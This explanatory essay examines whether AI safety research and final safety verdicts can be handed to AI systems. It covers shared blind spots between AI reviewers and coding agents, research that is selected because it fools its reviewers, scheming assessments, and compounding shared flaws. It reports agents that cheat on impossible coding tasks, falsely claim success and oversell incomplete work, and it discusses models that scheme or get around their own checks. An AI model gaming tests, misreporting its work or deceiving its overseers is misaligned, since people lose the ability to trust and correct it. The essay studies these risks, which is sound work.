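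Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real tools give false assurances. It also covers only single functions written in C or C++. But the remedy should be worth trying elsewhere, since it takes little more than a second request to the model.

### When the checker and the worker are the same model

Codex's reviewer and the agent that writes the code use the same underlying model for different tasks. If the agent misunderstands how a piece of software works, the reviewer may misunderstand it in the same way.

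Suppose an agent leaves 100 bugs in its code, and tests with bugs planted by people suggest that the reviewer catches 80%. If 30 of the agent's bugs come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and it catches only 10% of those and 80% of the rest, it will find 59 bugs instead of 80. A second pass by the same reviewer would raise the total to only about 73, even if missing a bug the first time made it no more likely to miss that bug again. Two unrelated reviewers who each caught 80% would find 96 between them.

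The evidence from Codex is mixed. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for changes written by people. When the reviewer had less computing time, its catch rate on known bugs also fell faster for AI-written code. Both results could be due to blind spots that the reviewer shares with the model that wrote the code, or to subtler bugs in that code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on AI-written and human-written code, and watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks.

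Using a checker from another company may help, but different models also share weaknesses. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet's mistakes overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's. Liu and Gao found that models from all four companies they tested tended to trust false assurances. Planted bugs can reveal such weaknesses if they come from the right source. The bugs planted in the CriticGPT study were harder for people to spot than the ones ChatGPT made naturally, and a catch rate measured on one kind may not hold for the other. When an organisation tests what its reviewer misses in an agent's work, it should therefore include real mistakes by the agent that users, tests or human reviewers later found.

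## Whether safety research and the final safety verdict can be handed over

Running code often exposes its mistakes, so an organisation can collect them and test its reviewer on them. Mistakes in AI safety research can stay hidden for much longer, and a developer may rely on that research when deciding whether to release a powerful system. Even so, automating this research is the main plan of many AI companies, according to *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*.

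Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a version of the plan in 2022, in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. People would build an AI researcher just good enough to help them make faster progress on alignment, instead of trying to solve it once and for all. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* explains that the AI would produce most of the research and people would concentrate on evaluating it. Leike wanted the AI's scope to be narrow. It would not need internet access, long-term goals, a persistent memory or permission to run arbitrary code, and people would discard any result they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

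The following year OpenAI set up a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) gives the team's deadline as four years.

### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

The plan relies on the premise that evaluating research takes less work than producing it. Leike points out that this is true of many things. Spectators who could never play professional football can tell who is winning, and comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one. He also gives exceptions. For example, writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine.

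For research, he relies mainly on an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes about 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet committees that judged the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

The 77% agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because committees reject most papers. If each accepts a quarter of them, two committees deciding at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. With 77% agreement, the other committee would have rejected about 46% of the papers that one committee accepted. Two committees can also agree and be wrong, because they share a mistaken idea. The experiment does show that reviewers learn something useful in about a hundredth of the time it takes to write a paper, but it doesn't show that they would catch one serious flaw.

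Leike acknowledged in 2022 that such examples don't prove the premise for alignment research, although he claims in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that it holds there too. He was also unsure how much easier evaluation is when nobody can test the work in the real world. For example, if a program might be dangerous to run, a reviewer has to find its flaws by reading the code, and it may be quicker to write a new program.

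He adds that if people can't recognise good alignment research, purely human research has a problem too, because someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone to use the solution. A participant in the online discussion of his proposal argued instead that people are easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, so they might confidently adopt a bad solution.

### Selecting for research that fools its reviewers

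In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected that if developers select research for looking good to reviewers, they also select for whatever fools reviewers. He thinks this removes the advantage that evaluating research has over producing it.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 research proposals, of which 200 are sound, 760 have flaws that reviewers notice, and 40 have flaws that reviewers miss. The reviewers accept 240, and 83% of those are sound. If developers then train the AI to write only proposals like the accepted ones, about 833 of its next 1,000 will be sound and 167 will have flaws that reviewers miss. The AI will be far more useful, but reviewers will catch none of its flawed proposals, down from 95%, because training has removed every kind of flaw they could see.

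If only ten of the original 1,000 had been sound and 40 again had hidden flaws, 80% of the AI's proposals would be wrong after the same training, and the reviewers would accept them all.

Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate as an oversight method, replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise good work far more easily than they can produce it, even without a formal statement of the problem. In other fields, where everything depends on complicated judgements, evaluating work is not much easier than producing it. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with some parts much easier to evaluate than others.

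Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy only where people have precise mathematical versions of the concepts they care about, and that alignment doesn't have these yet. Christiano thought that people could recognise good versions more easily than invent them.

Wentworth also offered a counting argument that nearly all ten-page documents that a reviewer would take for a good alignment proposal are bad. Being good is a further complicated requirement beyond looking good, and each such requirement exponentially shrinks the number of possible documents.

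Christiano objected that this argument applies equally to documents people write and would make the reviewer's skill almost irrelevant, which he found obviously wrong. The count measures how many bad proposals could exist, not how often an author writes one. In the example above, the results differ because the AI began with five sound proposals for every convincing bad one in the first case, and one sound proposal for every four convincing bad ones in the second.

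Wentworth replied that human authors can examine their own reasoning, and that they find it harder to fake a whole line of thought than to fake its result. An AI may think so differently from people that it could invent a human-looking line of reasoning more easily than follow one. Reviewers would then learn much less from checking the producer of the work. Carlsmith also expects this check to be harder with AIs than with human colleagues.

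In his reply, Leike doubted that people alone could reject every bad proposal, but he was more optimistic that people with AI assistance could judge proposals better than they could write them. He noted that rejecting good proposals would do little harm, because more computing power could produce others. The later experiments with assisted reviewers give mixed support at best to his optimism about assisted judgment, since some kinds of help made people worse at judging the items that the AI got wrong.

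### Hidden flaws in ordinary goods

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces the dispute to a wider disagreement about delegation. He writes that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as a keyboard or a water bottle, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had never noticed. These flaws make his life worse, and he would have paid to avoid them, but manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice.

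Wentworth expects AI-written alignment research to disappoint because its customers don't know what to look for. He compares it to portable air conditioners with a single hose, which the two men once argued about at length. These blow cool air into the room, but they also pump indoor air outside, which draws warm air in through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cool air and may never think about the warm air.

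Wentworth presents Christiano as believing that checking solutions is generally easy, but this is Wentworth's guess. In the 2022 discussion, Christiano made the more modest claim that recognising good work can be difficult and still be easier than producing it. A commenter on Wentworth's post drew the same distinction and added that people benefit enormously from relying on things they could not have made. Wentworth and Christiano could both be right about a refrigerator, which may have several hidden flaws and still be much better than anything its owner could build.

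For safety research, the damage a single hidden flaw can do probably matters more than how common such flaws are. A refrigerator with a noisy motor still keeps the milk cold. In Wentworth's more worrying example, 100 workers build an expensive product that they can try only once, and it fails if any of them makes a mistake. Even after the failure, a worker who made one connector might not know whether it was at fault.

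Wentworth thinks his claim about ordinary goods is testable, but that testing it would be expensive because someone would have to study many products in depth. He also thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully hand over most alignment work, though he considers failure more likely.

### Three kinds of safety research

Christiano's remark that some strands of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others suggests handing those over first. Carlsmith works this out by sorting research according to how people judge it:

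| Kind of research | Example | How people judge it |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Making a model flatter its users less often | A measured score improves |
| Normal science | Working out what a part of a model does | Experiments, predictions and further tests |
| Conceptual | Choosing an overall strategy for building advanced AI safely | Thinking and arguing |

He is fairly optimistic about automating the kinds in the first two rows. People have a good record of evaluating work in physics and biology, where experiments can show that a theory is wrong, and in mathematics, where others can check a proof. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI's work in these fields, and the methods they develop should carry over to alignment experiments. But he warns that these methods might arrive too late, after AI has already automated the research that makes AI more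 capable.

Conceptual research worries him more. People have argued about philosophy and the long-term future for centuries and still disagree, because nobody can look up the answer afterwards. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* gives an example from AI safety. In 2021 many people couldn't tell whether Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent researcher, was right about how suddenly AI would advance. An AI could make equally reasonable points on either side, and readers still couldn't tell who was right.

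Carlsmith classifies research by how people can test its results, not by how much abstract thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity required new concepts of space and time, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because it made predictions that astronomers could check.

He proposes using easier kinds of research to help with conceptual research. Developers would first automate experimental alignment research, then have the AIs run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging AI. Some experiments could test which forms of assistance make reviewers more accurate. Others could improve methods for checking an AI when people can't grade its output. People could then apply the best methods to conceptual work.

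Some researchers want to make more safety research measurable by a score. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) makes this case for auditing, the investigation of a model for bad behaviour. Richard Ngo objected in a comment that great science comes from new concepts, which people can't compare numerically with the old ones. If he is right, an AI that excels at raising scores may still not produce the ideas the field most needs.

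Readers of Carlsmith's essay had a related worry that an experiment may not measure what researchers think it does. Carlsmith agrees that people still have to interpret the results, and that they need a clear enough idea of what they want to measure to notice when one measurement captures it better than another. He thinks repeated experiments make this manageable, as they do in other sciences.

### Why errors might go unnoticed

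Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are less confident about this. They say the research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment of the next AI system, which they define as an estimate of how likely it is that the system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). The assessment could be a detailed risk report or one person's judgement.

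In the plan they examine, people first establish that one AI agent isn't scheming. That agent helps assess its successor, which helps assess the next, and people hand over more of the work each time. An early mistake could therefore affect everything that follows. If each assessment had a 2% chance of wrongly approving an agent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten generations would be about 18%. An agent that deliberately sabotaged the research would make matters worse, but their argument assumes that none does.

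A task is crisp if it has clear standards of success on which experts agree, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where people's judgement goes wrong systematically.

A safety assessment contains at least two such tasks. Developers can't give a possibly dangerous AI a real opportunity to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. The first task is to judge how much they can infer about the real system from these substitutes. The second is to combine all the evidence into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues mention a third, deciding which research to pursue, which is much like the foundation director's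 problem.

Even work that looks clear-cut involves judgement calls. An AI that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, and how to interpret what the model did. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes may never notice these choices, as in the trial with the farming analysts.

Human scientists make errors of judgement too. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up this idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Scientists recover from such errors because later work exposes them. But if a safety assessment is wrong, people may find out only after they have released a dangerous system.

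Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors could be harder to spot in AI-written research than in human research. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, as in the example of the 1,000 proposals. AIs also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, a mistake a human researcher probably wouldn't make. AIs can produce so many studies that reviewers have to hurry. And research on systems far more capable than people might eventually rest on arguments that people can't follow.

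Errors can also compound when agents design their own measures. If an agent invents an honesty score that ignores misleading omissions, every later study that tries to raise that score will have the same flaw.

There is less evidence for these claims than for the existence of errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models now have successors. The tests show that agents often misreport their work when they can't succeed, but Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and their argument is mainly a prediction about harder tasks. An AI could also make fewer errors than human researchers, which might outweigh the greater difficulty of spotting each one.

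### Ten studies that share one flaw

Even if each study is sound when judged alone, people can combine the results wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same wrong theory of how AI agents work, they could all be wrong.

Suppose a developer initially thinks a new model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. A safe model passes every study, and an unsafe one passes each study half the time. If the ten studies are independent, an unsafe model passes them all with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. After ten passes, the chance that the model is unsafe is therefore about 0.1%.

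Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, in which case an unsafe model passes every one. With q for the chance of this shared flaw, an unsafe model passes all ten studies with probability

(1 − q) × (1/2)¹⁰ + q

For q = 0.1 this is about 0.101, and the chance that the model is unsafe after ten passes is 9.2%. A developer who treated the studies as independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of more than 90. Even if the chance of a shared flaw were only 1%, the risk would be 1.1%, about 11 times the developer's estimate.

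Reviewing the studies one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because the error becomes large only when somebody combines the results. After a single pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is 35% if the developer allows for the 10% chance of a flaw and 33% if not.

More studies of the same kind don't help much. Twenty passes would lower the risk only from 9.2% to 9.1%, while a developer who assumed the studies were independent would think it had fallen to one in a million. One extra study that didn't depend on the assumption would lower the risk to 4.8%.

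Shared flaws can arise because the agents have the same training data and internal settings, the reviewers have the same biases, or the studies use the same research methods. Some are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others involve whole groups of papers and don't show up when the papers are compared in pairs. Shared flaws can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

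A developer could base the assessment on only a few important papers, which would leave fewer connections to understand. But if an AI picks the papers, the developer has to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### Training on easier tasks, or splitting up the hard one

People can't reliably grade the hardest judgements, so training an AI directly on their grades would teach it their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

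One approach is to train the AI on a related task that people can grade. For example, developers might want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would learn what makes models honest or dishonest. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the AI could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. Developers also couldn't tell whether the training had worked if nobody could judge the new experiments.

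AIs have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this is weak evidence that they will become good at tasks where people's opinions are wrong. Replying to people who expect the skill to spread to all fuzzy tasks, Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can usually recognise good writing, so developers could train AIs on their opinions.

The other approach is scalable oversight, which can involve splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the parts will still be fuzzy. For example, experts assessing a model's safety may disagree about how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. Splitting is still worthwhile if people judge the parts better than they judge the whole, but nobody yet knows how often they do.

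The answers then have to be combined. Debate usually treats a claim as a chain of logical steps, so finding one false step refutes it. A safety assessment combines many interdependent probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't handle this well enough. The ten studies would pass such a check if the judge examined each one correctly and then multiplied the results.

They suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score for the condensed version. People would have less to read and fewer connections to keep track of. However, a summary can score well by faithfully reproducing wrong conclusions, so condensing the ten studies would preserve their shared flaw unless somebody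 looked for it separately.

Researchers can at least test these methods on questions with known answers. They could give non-experts a problem that experts can judge reliably, and see whether a method brings the non-experts closer to the experts' answer. They could also use finished research projects that are too recent to be in an AI's training data, or have one team hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Such experiments would show how often the methods catch research errors, but only on problems that some people can already solve.

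### How well AI does research now

Carlsmith's plan requires AIs that can do good experimental research, and there is now some evidence on whether they can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe an Anthropic fellowship project in which agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results.

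Each failure had three to five public tests. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across the tests, so a method that failed to improve even one test scored zero overall. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

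On that hidden test, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect, this would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly to an audit in which another AI held longer conversations with the model. But when agents worked on only one test, their improvements didn't generalise. These results support Bowkis and colleagues' warning about substitutes, but also show that using several different tests can reduce the problem.

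The best AI method also beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which people had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI because the people submitted 30 ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

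Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour for the use of the AI model, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, not counting the computing power for training.

Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because an objective test, not a fallible person, decides whether a method works. That is true of the search for methods, but people still had to decide that the tests measured deception or flattery, and an AI graded the answers on some of them. Most of the agents' work belongs in the first row of Carlsmith's table and is little evidence of whether they could decide what to measure.

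The agents also had much wider scope than Leike first had in mind. They searched the web, ran their own code and kept a memory file between sessions. The researchers relied on other limits, such as blocking access to the hidden test and having a monitor approve all code before it ran. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had some of the same blind spots as the agents.

Agents may be able to run experiments well before they can reliably interpret the results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models sometimes oversell incomplete work. This does little harm when a score would reveal the exaggeration, as in the fellowship project, where a separate evaluator tested every trained model. A safety assessment may have no such score, and a reader might take an exaggerated conclusion as another reason to approve the model.

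### Would bootstrapping reach the verdict?

Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues, but they disagree less about the final assessment than that suggests. Carlsmith accepts that the case for a system's safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this for the first AI that matches top human researchers, without much conceptual help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that human judgement is good enough even for that.

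Bootstrapping could make the assessment easier to check if automated experiments found a form of assistance that made people reliably better at combining related evidence. But researchers would have to develop and test the method on questions with known answers, then trust it on a question whose answer is unknown. Carlsmith recognises that such experiments are harder to run for conceptual work and may show that even the best methods don't help much. He also stresses that the plan needs time, money and computing power, which developers might not provide while competing to build more capable systems.

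Another reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that developers don't have to get everything right the first time. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards with each new model. So far they have been able to release a model, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next one. This works while failures are visible and recoverable. It would be less useful for the first system whose failure could be catastrophic, because all earlier successes would have come from weaker systems.

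Having people make the final safety verdict doesn't by itself make it more accurate. The people who sign the assessment may have the same blind spots as the AI they helped train, and may be relying on thousands of AI-written studies they haven't read. But a human verdict does keep somebody accountable, and it lets people use AI for the parts they can check. For example, an AI could search the evidence for shared assumptions, and a person could confirm any it found. If the AI reported finding none, that should count for much less.

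A developer can also delay the release and look for better evidence, rather than choose between a human verdict and an AI verdict on the evidence it already has. Suppose the developer of the model in the ten-study example would accept a 1% chance that it is unsafe. If it treated the studies as independent, it would estimate the risk at 0.1% and release the model. If it allowed for a 10% chance of a shared flaw, it would estimate the risk at 9.2% and wait. Four more studies that didn't depend on the doubtful assumption or on one another would lower the estimate to about 0.6%, if the model passed them all.
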